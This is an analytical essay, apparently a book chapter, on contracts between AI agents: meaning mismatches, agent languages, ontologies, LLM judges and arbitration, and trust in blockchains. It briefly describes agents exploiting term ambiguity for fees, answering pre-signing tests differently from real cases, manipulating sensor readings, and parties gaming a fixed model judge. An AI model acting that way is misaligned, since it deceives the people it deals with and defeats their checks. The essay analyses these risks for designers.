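The problem is harder when the two sides disagree about which cases a concept covers. Suppose the travel agency's agent counts a hotel room as booked if the hotel has issued a confirmation, while the family counts it as booked if the hotel is still holding it for them. They agree about a room that the hotel has confirmed and kept, but disagree if the hotel confirms a room and then gives it to someone else. No formula converts one meaning into the other, because a confirmation on Monday doesn't determine whether the hotel is holding the room on Friday. Proof-carrying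 contracts leave the booking service to handle this difference, under the fidelity assumption.

Ordinary use is a poor test for such a difference. If hotels give away one in 100 confirmed rooms, an agent that made 50 bookings would have a 61% chance of seeing no disagreement.

A counterpart may also lack the concept. The firm's software might represent rows and columns but not patients. A better definition of "duplicate" wouldn't help, because any definition the clinic cared about would mention patients. The clinic would have to settle for a test on rows, such as matching names and birth dates.

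### Languages designed for agents

In the 1990s, researchers tried to give software agents common languages with exact meanings, separating a message's type, such as informing or asking, from its content. An early one, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), came out of a US defence research programme. *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* (Labrou and Finin, 1998) describes the meaning of KQML's message types through the "cognitive" states of the agents that use them. France Télécom's language, Arcol, also tied meaning to beliefs and intentions, and the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, based its draft language on Arcol. In Arcol, an agent may inform another that a statement is true only if it believes the statement and has established that the other agent doesn't.

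Such rules suit an assistant talking to a cooperative user, which was Arcol's original purpose, but they don't suit bargaining. The clinic's agent couldn't close a negotiation by saying "so the price is $500", because the firm's agent would already believe it. The rules also require agents to be sincere, which a clinic can't assume of a stranger.

Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objects that nobody can uniformly determine the beliefs and intentions of independent agents built in different ways. Most programs don't keep a list of beliefs that an inspector could search. Even if two programs kept identical lists, they might act differently because the rest of their code differed. If the firm's agent falsely reports that it has deleted the records, an outsider can't tell whether the agent believed the report, and so can't tell whether it broke the rules of the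 language.

*Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) treats this as a problem of testing whether a program respects the meaning of the messages it sends in a given language. Checking the form of the messages is trivial, but checking their meaning was impossible for FIPA's language because researchers didn't know how to attribute beliefs and intentions of the kind its definitions relied on to a program.

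Wooldridge's alternative uses a definition of knowledge that applies to any program. A program knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible state of the whole system where the program's memory and its place in its code are the same as they are now. Suppose the firm's program sets a marker to 1 only after erasing the records, and no other program can restore them. The records are then gone in every state where the marker is 1, so when the marker is 1, the program knows they are gone and may report it. If a backup program could restore the records without changing the marker, the firm's program wouldn't know they were gone, and its report would break the rules even if it happened to be true.

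An engineer can settle such questions with a formal proof. Wooldridge also included two kinds of promise in the language: to do something before a stated condition becomes true, and not to do something until it does. He offered the language only as a proof of concept. A tester needs the programs' source code, which the firm may want to keep secret, and a model of everything else in the system that could affect the facts.

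Singh and others instead defined a message's meaning by how it changes a public, shared record of who owes what to whom. If the firm's agent quotes $500 and the clinic's agent accepts in time, the firm owes the job at that price, whatever its agent believed or intended. Auctions work the same way, since a winning bidder owes the price even if she never meant to pay.

This made compliance much easier to check. Anyone who can see the messages and the resulting conduct can tell whether the firm has kept its commitments, and the firm doesn't have to reveal its code. But a message no longer implies anything about the sender's state of mind. Under the older definitions, a sender that followed the rules intended to do what it promised, and that intention would have helped the clinic predict what the firm's agent would do in cases the promise didn't cover.

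Public commitments also don't settle what the content of a message means. The shared record can show that the firm owes "a file without duplicates" while the two sides disagree about what a duplicate is. Even the message types have proved hard to standardise. In the course slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2018) argues that a single broad meaning for each type is rarely adequate and that developers add further meanings without documenting them. He recommends that each application define its own types in terms of commitments.

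### Matching vocabularies

To settle what their terms mean, two agents can share an ontology, an explicit account of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. An ontology for travel might specify that every booking has one hotel, one guest and a status. If each agent already has its own ontology, a matching program can compare their names, definitions, structure and sample data and propose pairs of equivalent terms.

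A program that matches terms accurately can still make mistakes in a contract. If it pairs 95% of terms correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that it pairs all the terms in a 20-term contract correctly is about 36%. A reviewer can improve on this by first checking the terms that payment depends on. But a difference in what two terms cover is easiest to miss when the pair looks plausible. "Booked" and "reserved" look like a good match even if the two hotels do different things after sending the confirmation. A concept that only one side has can't be matched at all.

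The Semantic Web, proposed in the early 2000s, was a plan for publishers to label data across the web using shared ontologies so that software agents could act on it. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, attribute its limited adoption to the difficulty of agreeing on ontologies at scale and the cost of labelling. They argue that designers have since come to rely on language models, instead of labels, to interpret the data.

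The main protocols for today's agents follow that approach. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024, connects agents to tools. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from April 2025, lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. According to Mittal, an MCP tool has a name, a description and a schema that fixes the types of its inputs and outputs, while an A2A agent publishes a card that lists its skills. A schema for a hotel tool could require a date and a price and specify that the tool returns the status "booked". A caller could learn from the schema how to use the tool, but would have to rely on the description, which is in ordinary language, for the meaning of "booked". A schema that required only a number would have accepted the orbiter's figures.

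Extensions to these protocols mostly address who is making a claim. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning each advertised skill into a signed credential. A caller could verify who issued the credential and that it belongs to this agent, matches the agent's permissions and is still current. Of the nine topics in the design, four are only placeholders, including labels for meaning. The family could therefore establish that a known distributor had issued the skill "book hotel rooms" to the agency's agent, but not what the distributor meant by "book".

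Mittal's proposed listings would help a little more. An agent would state, for example, that it summarises one type of clause correctly about 91% of the time on a named benchmark. A caller who read the benchmark's marked answers could see what its designers counted as a correct summary.

Shared ontologies are also returning inside single systems. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes LAMP, in which three agents that plan, build and verify all consult one ontology through MCP instead of relying only on what their models have learned. Sharing an ontology is easier when one team designs all the agents. The clinic and the firm would first have to agree on one, which proved difficult for the Semantic Web.

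### When an agent changes its model of the world

Two agents that agree on every term today may stop agreeing when one of them adopts a better model of the world. The change can also affect that agent's own goals. If a goal refers to things in the old model, it may not be well defined in the new one. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, it has to work out what it was trying to achieve.

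The same problem can arise in a contract. Suppose the firm has promised to delete its copy of the clinic's records, then moves to a storage system that splits files into pieces and stores identical pieces only once, even when they belong to different files. The firm no longer has a separate copy to delete. Deleting every piece of the records might destroy other clients' files, and keeping the shared pieces might leave some of the clinic's data behind.

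De Blanc's remedy is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old goal. A program searches for two translations, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. The program takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back. This prediction should be close to the new model's. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

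De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches matched the new right-hand square with the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The new middle square matched the old second and third squares with a probability of about 0.5 each.

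Suppose the agent had promised never to stand on the second square. Under this translation, the new middle square has about a 0.5 probability of being forbidden. An agent weighing pros and cons could use that probability, but a gate has to either allow the step or block it, so someone would have to decide what the promise should now mean.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes impractical for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, so it wouldn't directly translate between two companies' agents whose sensors or actions differ.

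One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent's builders care about the world outside, and the agent may find a way to manipulate the readings. Contract writers face a similar choice. The term "The Airlock has received a signed confirmation" keeps its meaning however anyone's model of hotels changes, but meeting it doesn't guarantee the family the room they want.

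### Whether capable agents will converge

Some of this difficulty might disappear if capable agents arrived at similar concepts on their own. De Blanc's reason to expect this is that two models of the same reality should resemble that reality and therefore each other. For instance, an agent that predicts medical records well will probably come to represent patients, not just rows, because a single patient can explain why two differently spelled entries share an address and a history of asthma.

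Present-day agents offer some support, since language models can often use an unfamiliar tool after reading a description in ordinary language, with no shared ontology. Zou and colleagues cite a count of over 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits in early 2026, which suggests developers find the approach workable but doesn't measure how often models misread a term. Models may also agree more because they share training data than because of how the world is, so two agents could share a reading of "duplicate" that the clinic never intended.

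Similar concepts don't guarantee similar usage, either. The engineers on the orbiter project knew what impulse was and how to convert pounds to newtons. KQML's users shared a language but developed so many dialects that agents from different projects couldn't understand one another. More capable agents might have caught some of these errors, for example by noticing that two sets of thruster figures always differed by a factor of 4.45, but only if they had access to both sets.

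Convergence also doesn't remove a motive to exploit an ambiguity. The agency's agent may know exactly what the family means by "booked" and still insist on the other reading because that reading earns the fee sooner. To predict that, the family needs to know the agent's goals as well as its vocabulary.

Before signing, the clinic can use borderline cases to test whether the two sides mean the same thing. It could ask the firm's agent to sort 40 pairs of entries, including twins at one address, a patient who changed her surname, and a father and son with the same name. An agent that relies on software that only compares rows will probably get the surname case wrong. If the agent agrees with the clinic on all 40, it would probably disagree on no more than about 7% of similar cases. This assumes that the agent sorts the test pairs the way it will sort the real ones, but an agent that gains from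 a narrower reading of the terms has a reason to sort them differently.

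## Fixed rules and judgment-based standards

Even if the clinic and the firm mean the same thing by "delivery", they still have to choose how to write the deadline. Their contract could require delivery by 17:00 on Friday, or delivery within a reasonable time. The Friday deadline is a rule because the parties settle its content before anyone acts, whereas "within a reasonable time" is a standard because someone decides what it required only after seeing what happened.

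### What rules and standards cost

In an influential comparison, *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues that a rule usually costs more to write, because someone has to work out the right answer before any case has come up. A standard usually costs more to use, because a firm has to guess what it requires when planning a job, and a judge has to work it out again if there is a dispute. Rules therefore suit cases that are frequent and alike, since the main cost of a rule arises only once, while that of a standard recurs with every case.

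Rules also produce errors. The Friday deadline is over-inclusive, catching conduct it shouldn't, if the firm delivers at 17:10 because the clinic's server was down. It is under-inclusive, missing conduct it should catch, if the firm finishes on Monday but holds the file until Friday while the clinic waits.

Suppose a group of clinics wants one deadline clause for all its cleaning jobs. These are invented figures:

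| | Timetable (rule) | "Reasonable time" (standard) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the clause, once | $2,000 | $50 |
| Finding out what it requires, per job | $1 | $20 |
| Disputes, per job | $0 | $40 (one job in ten, at $400) |
| Wrong outcomes, per job | $10 (5% of jobs, at $200) | $4 (2% of jobs, at $200) |

After *n* jobs, the timetable has cost 2,000 + 11*n* dollars and the standard has cost 50 + 64*n* dollars. The timetable becomes cheaper at the 37th job. If the records varied so much that each timetable fitted only ten jobs, the standard would cost the clinics less.

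Kaplow separates the choice between a rule and a standard from the question of how detailed a clause should be. A rule can be simple or full of exceptions for server failures and public holidays. More exceptions reduce errors but make the rule harder to write and learn. He also points out that a clause can guide only people who know what it requires. The firm is more likely to follow a rule it can easily look up than a standard whose content is decided after the job is over.

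### Making a standard executable

An ordinary program can check whether a Friday deadline was met by comparing two times. To check whether something was done in a reasonable time, it needs a procedure for deciding from the facts what counts as reasonable. The parties could write one, such as allowing an hour for every thousand records, but that would replace the judgment-based standard with a fixed rule.

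The parties can also name a judge in advance. The contract then requires a record that this judge found the delivery time reasonable, and a program can check whether the record exists. The escrow contract on Ethereum already does this by waiting for its evaluator's mark.

The hotel rating in the travel contract is another example. Ciliberto and colleagues call the judge an expert, a procedure that the parties fix at signing and whose verdict "counts as the truth". The expert can be a language model, as in that contract, a model that examines images, or a human reviewer. The Airlock's model of the expert tool covers the time when the expert is still deciding, every verdict it might record, and any cost or disclosure from consulting it.

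The Airlock reuses its first verdict when given the same evidence, because a language model's answers can vary. If a mediocre hotel scored 7 or more in one run out of ten, an agent that could ask ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one such score. An agent can still get a new verdict by submitting new photographs, so Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the contract specify what evidence the expert receives, limit repeated attempts, and state when new evidence justifies another look. They also advise the parties to test the expert on borderline and adversarial examples before signing. The proofs take the verdict as given, so they can't show that the expert judges hotels as the family would.

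### Arbitration for AI agents

Businesses already choose their judges in advance when they agree to have a private arbitrator, instead of a court, settle their disputes. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger, a company that builds legal infrastructure for AI agents, launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for deals between such agents. Google and IBM are among the founding contributors.

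According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, an agent retrieves the terms of the deal before paying, computes their fingerprint and compares it with the one quoted for the transaction. The payment record then includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its copy to show which terms applied. The terms can also specify the governing law and how to settle disputes. A worked example on the protocol's site names the association's commercial arbitration rules and New York.

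The association acknowledges that the protocol makes an agreement provable but does not make it enforceable. In the clinic's case, the fingerprint could prove that the parties agreed to "within a reasonable time", but an arbitrator would still have to decide whether Tuesday was reasonable.

That arbitrator may get help from AI. The association has launched an AI arbitrator, initially only for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents. According to AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), the parties must explicitly opt in, and the AI drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews.

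*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol from the company SwarmSync.AI, uses code to settle disputes such as whether a signature is valid or whether an agent exceeded its authority. If a client complains that the work meets every listed check but is unfit for its purpose, the dispute goes to arbitrators. A verifiable random draw picks them from a pool that the parties named beforehand, so neither side can choose. A panel of AI arbitrators decides disputes over deals of up to $1,000, with a target of four hours, and people decide the larger ones. Stone claims that about 40% of cases in decentralised arbitration are about ambiguous specifications rather than whether someone acted. SwarmSync.AI would run the first pool of arbitrators, so it has an interest in that figure.

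### How well language models judge

Whether the clinic should accept a language model as its judge depends partly on how often models agree with qualified people. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two judges each pass half the files, they would agree half the time by chance, so agreeing on 90% of files gives a kappa of (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

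People largely agree when they score whether answers are accurate. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), pairs of human raters had an average kappa of 0.801, and the models that passed a test of human-likeness scored between 0.781 and 0.816. Only models close to the human average could pass the test, so these scores show that some models can match people at this task, but not how many can.

Both people and models agree less when the question is vaguer. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), groups of three legal experts each scored 50 mediation cases on one measure. The experts' agreement (kappa) was 0.613 on the risk that the parties would go to court, 0.529 on how far the parties had reached consensus, and 0.344 on how satisfied they were. Models agreed with the experts' majority view about as well, with kappas from 0.229 to 0.358 on satisfaction. On a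 question like that, the clinic may lose little accuracy by replacing the human judge with a model, but mainly because a second human judge would often disagree with the first.

Such disagreement makes comparisons hard to interpret. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of 16 experts had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.158, while a model's scores correlated much more strongly with the experts' average. This comparison favors the model, because an average of 16 scores is far less erratic than one person's score. A seventeenth expert no better than the others would also have a correlation of about 0.34 with that average.

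*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared how three models and three people scored legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On how comprehensive the reasoning was, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, on a scale where chance gives 0. But each model's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average score, between 0.16 and 0.33. The study's warning against simply substituting a model for human evaluators is sensible, although the average score of three people who hardly agree is a poor benchmark for any judge.

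Several studies have found that models agree with one another more than people do. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a Thai experiment, shows where the difference arises. Three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 bar-exam answers. All 29 agreed well where the grading regulations prescribed how to mark. Where the regulations gave no instruction, the examiners split between two coherent readings. Under one, a missing citation was a flaw within a grade band, and under the other, it determined the band. The models overwhelmingly adopted the reading most examiners preferred.

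*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found a similar pattern when models filled gaps in contracts. Their answers converged across model families, settings and prompts, while people disagreed much more. This helps parties who want to know in advance how a judge will decide, but it hurts two parties who both hold the minority reading. If the clinic and the firm share an unusual view of when a job is complete and don't write it down, a model will probably impose the usual one. Picking the model that agrees best with a panel of people won't help because, according to the Thai study, this method selects for the majority reading.

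Models' judgments aren't always stable, however. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether extracted passages explained the outcome of a human-rights case. Their verdicts on the same document often conflicted, while the legal expert's were stable. The study also gave the models examples of the expert's explanations, as either brief notes or polished prose, to test whether wording affected their verdicts. On one of the two questions, almost every version reached fair agreement with the expert (a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4). But 30 documents are too few to establish whether polish makes a difference.

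### Writing for the judge

A party to a contract gains by presenting its case in whatever way the judge rewards. A hotel can more easily write a description that impresses the expert if the expert is a fixed model. If the hotel knows the model and the prompt, it may be able to test drafts in private, where the Airlock's limit on repeated requests doesn't apply.

Suppose ratings for different wordings of the same facts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A hotel that would score 5.5 on average could try 20 descriptions on its own copy of the model and submit the highest-rated one. That description would score about 7.4 on average, enough to satisfy the family's contract.

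The Airlock could choose the evidence itself, for instance by drawing 30 guest reviews at random from several sites. The hotel would then have to influence many reviews instead of writing one description. Or a neutral third party could write the prompt, publish only its fingerprint, and reveal the text after the verdict. The hotel couldn't rehearse against the exact judge, but the family and the agency couldn't test it before signing either. A human arbitrator is harder to rehearse against but costs much more. For a small deal, the parties could let the model decide and give either side the right to a human review at its own expense.

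### Whether AI removes the need to choose

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett (2015) predict that technology will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. They expect lawmakers to state complex goals and software to turn them into "micro-directives", specific instructions for the situation at hand. In the clinic's case, the contract would require delivery within a reasonable time, and software would instruct the firm to deliver by 14:00 on Thursday. The parties would get the flexibility of a standard and the certainty of a rule.

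Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that it will become easier to foresee how courts will apply standards as software gets better at searching past decisions and predicting new ones. This would reduce the main disadvantage of standards, their unpredictability, while keeping their ability to adapt to new facts.

A model named as judge in a contract could bring both benefits, because the firm could describe the job to it before starting work and ask how long would be reasonable. Suppose asking the model costs $1 a job and a dispute costs $10 instead of $400, which adds an average of another $1 a job. If the model gets 2% of jobs wrong, the standard costs $6 a job in all, compared with $11 for the timetable, and the timetable never becomes cheaper overall. If the model gets 6% wrong, the standard costs $14 a job and the timetable is cheaper after 650 jobs. AI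 might also cut the cost of writing the timetable from $2,000 to $200, in which case, at the same 6% error rate, the timetable would be cheaper after 50 jobs. Even when judgement is cheap, then, the choice depends on how often the model's verdict differs from what the parties would have wanted, which studies of agreement with outside experts measure only indirectly.

The opposing view is that a fixed judge is a rule under Kaplow's test, which asks whether a clause gets its content before or after the conduct. Apart from random variation between runs, a fixed model with a fixed prompt settles the outcome of every possible case on the day the parties sign. But the parties can't look up what it requires in a case they haven't tested, so they face the uncertainty of a standard. They may also be stuck in 2029 with a reading of "reasonable" that suited 2026, even if trade customs have changed.

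Supporters of fixed judges can fairly reply that a model, unlike a written deadline, can take account of a hurricane nobody foresaw, and that human judges may also follow rules that nobody has written down. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites evidence that compact decision rules can closely approximate the choices of experts, including judges. But it notes that algorithms can be far more complex than traditional legal rules, so the pattern behind a model's verdicts may be much harder to summarise. Eliot (2020), in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, raises the related worry that automated directives will be brittle, meaning they may fail badly in circumstances their makers didn't prepare for.

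### Predicting how the judge reads a purpose

The firm needs only a clock to follow the Friday deadline, but to follow a standard it has to predict how the judge will read the standard's purpose. A purpose can conflict with even plain wording. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a rule against shoes in an apartment, meant to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the letter of the rule but not its purpose, and a guest with muddy bare feet does the reverse. People weigh both letter and purpose when deciding whether a guest has broken the rule. The study found that language models' answers vary less than people's, so the firm might learn how a particular model resolves such conflicts by testing it on a few dozen of them.

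This requires the firm to understand only the judge, not the clinic. If the same judge serves thousands of contracts, the effort of learning how it decides is spread as widely as the effort of examining a reusable payment module.

The clinic's goals can still affect how a judge applies the standard, if there is evidence of them. Suppose the clinic needs the file for an inspection on Monday morning but never mentions this. A judge who sees only the contract and the size of the job may find that Tuesday was a reasonable time, and the firm may honestly have thought so too. If the clinic mentions the inspection in the contract, the judge will probably reject Tuesday, and the firm will know to deliver earlier. A standard therefore gives the clinic a reason to tell the firm part of what it wants. The Friday deadline would have protected the clinic without any explanation, as long as whoever wrote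 the deadline remembered the inspection.

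## Where trust goes in blockchains and zero-trust networks

A contract with clear terms and a fair judge still depends on the system that carries it out. Public blockchains and zero-trust networks both have a reputation for working without trust. A public blockchain lets strangers pay one another without a bank. A zero-trust network, a design that many companies and governments now use internally, gives a computer no special access just because it is plugged in at the office. Schneier argued that blockchains only move trust elsewhere, so the question for each design is who must still behave properly and what happens if they don't.

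### Seven groups behind an escrow payment

If the clinic locks its $500 in an escrow contract on a public blockchain, the money depends on up to seven groups of people. Each group has been involved in a well-known failure or dispute.

| Who must behave | What happened | Sum | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners or validators, who add entries to the record | In August 2020, someone rented most of the computing power behind a small blockchain, Ethereum Classic, and reversed their own payments. | About $5.6 million | The attacker could not spend anyone else's coins. |
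| Developers of the software that the network runs | In 2010, a bug let someone create bitcoins far beyond the planned total of 21 million. | 184 billion bitcoins | Developers released a fix within hours, and miners abandoned the faulty entries. |
| Authors of the contract | In June 2016, a thief drained an investment fund called The DAO. | About $50 million | Ethereum ran the contract exactly as written. |
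| Key holders | In February 2025, staff at the exchange Bybit approved a transfer that their screens misrepresented. | About $1.5 billion | The signatures were genuine. |
| Operators of a bridge, which holds coins on one blockchain and issues matching tokens on another | In March 2022, thieves obtained five of the nine keys to the Ronin bridge. | About $600 million | The blockchains on both sides ran normally. |
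| Oracles | In October 2022, a trader pushed up a price that the lending platform Mango Markets relied on. | About $110 million | The oracle reported prices that real trades had set. |
| Everyone who can agree to rewrite the record | In July 2016, most Ethereum users adopted software that took back The DAO's money. | About $50 million | A minority kept the old record running as Ethereum Classic. |

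In the first row, the attacker paid an exchange, traded the deposit for other money, withdrew that money, and then published a longer version of the record that left out the original payment. This attack requires a majority of the network's computing power, and it works only on the attacker's own payments because nobody can forge other people's signatures.

### Code that nobody can change, and code that somebody can

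The DAO raised about $150 million in the spring of 2016 and let its members withdraw their share of the fund. Its contract sent a member's ether, Ethereum's currency, before it reduced the member's balance. On Ethereum, sending ether to a contract also runs that contract's code, and the thief's code used each payment to trigger another withdrawal. A member with a balance of 100 could therefore withdraw 100 many times while the recorded balance was still 100. The thief took 3.6 million ether this way.

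The fund's rules kept the thief from spending the ether for several weeks, so users had time to argue about what to do. One side wanted to return the money. The other held that the contract's text was the whole agreement, so the thief had not broken it. The first side won over most users, and the network's new software moved the ether to a contract that paid refunds. Almost nine years later, some people called for Ethereum to undo the Bybit theft too, but those thieves could move the ether at once, and reversing the theft would have disturbed many unrelated transactions. Smaller networks still make such changes. Gnosis Chain changed its rules to recover $9 million of the funds stolen from Balancer, a trading protocol.

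*Are Blockchains Decentralized?* (Sultanik, Remie and colleagues, 2022), a study by the security company Trail of Bits funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, concluded that every widely used blockchain has a privileged group, the people who write and maintain its software, who could change the effect of past transactions. They can also do so by accident. In 2019, a planned Ethereum upgrade would have lowered the cost of certain operations. Some contracts relied on the old cost to block repeated withdrawals of the kind that drained The DAO, so the upgrade would have made them unsafe without changing their code. Someone noticed the problem by chance, just in time for the developers to delay the upgrade.

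An author can make a contract replaceable to repair bugs, but whoever can install a repair can also install a back door. If the clinic sends money to an escrow contract and the author replaces the contract's code before the network processes the payment, the network will apply the new code to the clinic's money. Sultanik and colleagues describe a choice between trusting that the programmers made no mistake and trusting the people who can change the program. The DAO's members lost out through the first kind of trust, and Bybit lost its money through the second.

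### What Bybit's signers saw

Bybit kept much of its ether in a cold wallet, whose keys stay off the internet, and several employees had to approve each transfer. They prepared transfers on a web page from a supplier, Safe{Wallet}, and signed them on separate devices. According to BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026), an attacker tricked one of the supplier's developers, took over their computer and planted code in the web page. The page showed an ordinary transfer, while the signing devices received an instruction to replace the wallet contract's code with the attacker's. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* adds that the page behaved normally except when Bybit was about to make a transaction.

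Requiring several signatures protects against one careless or dishonest employee, but it gave little protection here because all the signers relied on the same page. Their devices received the true instruction but displayed little of it in a form a person could understand. CTech reports that the security company Sygnia found no breach of Bybit's own systems. Bybit could have vetted every employee and understood each one's motives perfectly without discovering that the danger lay with a developer at another company.

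### How few people can disrupt a blockchain

A blockchain with thousands of computers might still depend on a few people. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties that could together disrupt a network. Sultanik and colleagues put it at four for Bitcoin. Bitcoin miners join pools that share their winnings, and the four largest pools had more than half of the network's computing power. Each pool connected to the rest of the network through a gateway computer, so a few gateways mattered more than most of the estimated 59,000 nodes.

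Ethereum's figure was two in January 2021 and three in April 2022. Many newer networks rely on validators, who lock up coins that they can lose for misconduct. Most of these networks stop if validators holding a third of the locked coins misbehave. In August 2021, reaching a third would have taken 25 validators on Avalanche, 19 on Solana and 2 on Polygon. Ethereum's new network, then still in preparation, listed 219,182 validators, but four depositors had provided over a third of the coins.

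These figures are old, and Ethereum replaced its miners with validators in September 2022, but both networks are still concentrated. In 2025 two pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, were finding about half of all new Bitcoin blocks, and Lido, a service that pools people's ether, held roughly a quarter of the ether that Ethereum's validators had locked up. Sultanik and colleagues also found that 60% of Bitcoin's traffic passed through three internet providers, which could read the unencrypted messages or drop them. Bitcoin's main software has since added encryption, which hides the messages' contents but doesn't stop a provider from dropping them.

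DSHR's Blog (2022) gives an economic reason to expect concentration in any network that anyone may join. If a participant's profit margin rises with the resources it contributes, large participants grow faster than small ones until a few dominate. Sultanik and colleagues point out that, to keep control spread out, running ten nodes would have to cost one operator more than it costs ten operators to run one each. Nobody knows how to arrange this without a trusted party that can tell whether ten nodes have one owner.

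### The oracle problem

Every computer on a blockchain must get the same result from a contract, so the contract can't look anything up outside the blockchain. If it fetched the price of ether from a website, one computer might read $2,000 and another, a second later, $2,001, and they could no longer agree on the record. Someone has to write the price into the record first, as a signed message that every computer can reuse. The computers can check the signature, but they can't check the price. Engineers call this the oracle problem.

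Oracles can cause losses through error as well as dishonesty. Xia and colleagues report that the lending protocol Moonwell lost $1.78 million in 2026 because of a misconfigured oracle. The oracle treated a token's price in ether as its price in dollars, so a token worth about $2,000 was priced at a little over $1. A similar confusion of units led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter.

Mango Markets lost far more, even though its oracle reported prices correctly. The platform let people borrow against their holdings. Avraham Eisenberg traded between two of his own accounts to build a large bet that MNGO, the platform's own token, would rise. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges from which the oracle took its price. Because few people traded the token, his purchases raised its price more than tenfold in under an hour. Mango's program counted the gain on his bet as collateral and let him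 withdraw about $110 million of other users' deposits. When the price fell, that collateral became nearly worthless.

A jury convicted Eisenberg of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that Judge Arun Subramanian vacated two of the convictions in May 2025 and acquitted him on the third, wire fraud. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge reasoned that the platform had no terms of service and never made users promise to repay. Its button said "borrow", but he thought it might as well have said "access collateral". He also reasoned that Eisenberg had not lied about what his collateral was worth, because the program measured that itself.

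Prosecutors appealed, arguing that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that the platform's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts healthy until they repaid. The dispute is therefore partly about whether "borrow" should be understood by what the program does or by what people ordinarily mean. The ruling doesn't establish that users may do anything the code allows. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge considered the platform's design relevant only to conduct on the platform. He assessed Eisenberg's trading elsewhere by its effect on the wider market.

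### Three remedies and what they assume

Designers have tried three main remedies for the oracle problem. The simplest is to ask several reporters and take the middle answer. With seven reporters, three liars can't push the middle answer outside the range of the four honest answers. If each reporter independently has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, there is about a 0.3% chance that at least four are. But if all seven read the same website, they will all be wrong whenever it is. Seven honest reporters would not have protected Mango Markets either, because the price really had risen on the exchanges.

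Another remedy is to require reporters to put up deposits, which they lose if they report falsely. Suppose seven reporters each deposit $50,000. A briber needs four of them and can cover their lost deposits for $200,000. This protects the clinic's $500 well but gives almost no protection for $110 million. The system also needs a way to tell which reports are false. If it simply punishes the minority, four bribed reporters keep their deposits and the three honest ones lose theirs.

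Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin described a cheaper attack in 2015. Suppose each reporter earns $10 for agreeing with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises $11 to every reporter who lies, but only if the majority still reports the truth. A liar gets $10 if most of the others lie and $11 if they don't. An honest reporter gets nothing in the first case and $10 in the second, so lying pays better either way. If all the reporters lie, the briber owes nothing. The reporters have to believe the promise, and a smart contract holding the briber's money would give them reason to. The technology that lets strangers rely on an oracle can therefore also be used to corrupt it. A reporter who cares about the truth for its own sake would resist the bribe, but the design has no way to select such reporters.

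The third remedy is a dispute period. Someone posts an answer with a deposit, and the answer stands unless someone else challenges it within, say, two hours. A challenge sends the question to a vote. This costs little as long as people answer honestly, but it assumes that somebody is watching, knows the truth and can afford to challenge, and that voters are honest. In March 2025, the betting site Polymarket had a market worth about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States by the end of the month. One participant, who cast about a quarter of the votes, helped settle it as "yes", although the two countries had signed nothing. The site admitted that this contradicted its users' expectations but gave no refunds.

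Xia and colleagues describe a draft standard in which a council of AI agents acts as the oracle. Each agent deposits money and commits to an answer before it sees the others'. This stops agents from copying one another, but agents built on the same model can still make the same errors. Any panel also creates a privacy problem for the clinic, because its members must read the file to judge whether it is clean. Seven reporters would protect the clinic's payment better than one, but seven strangers would then read the patients' records.

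### How a zero-trust network decides

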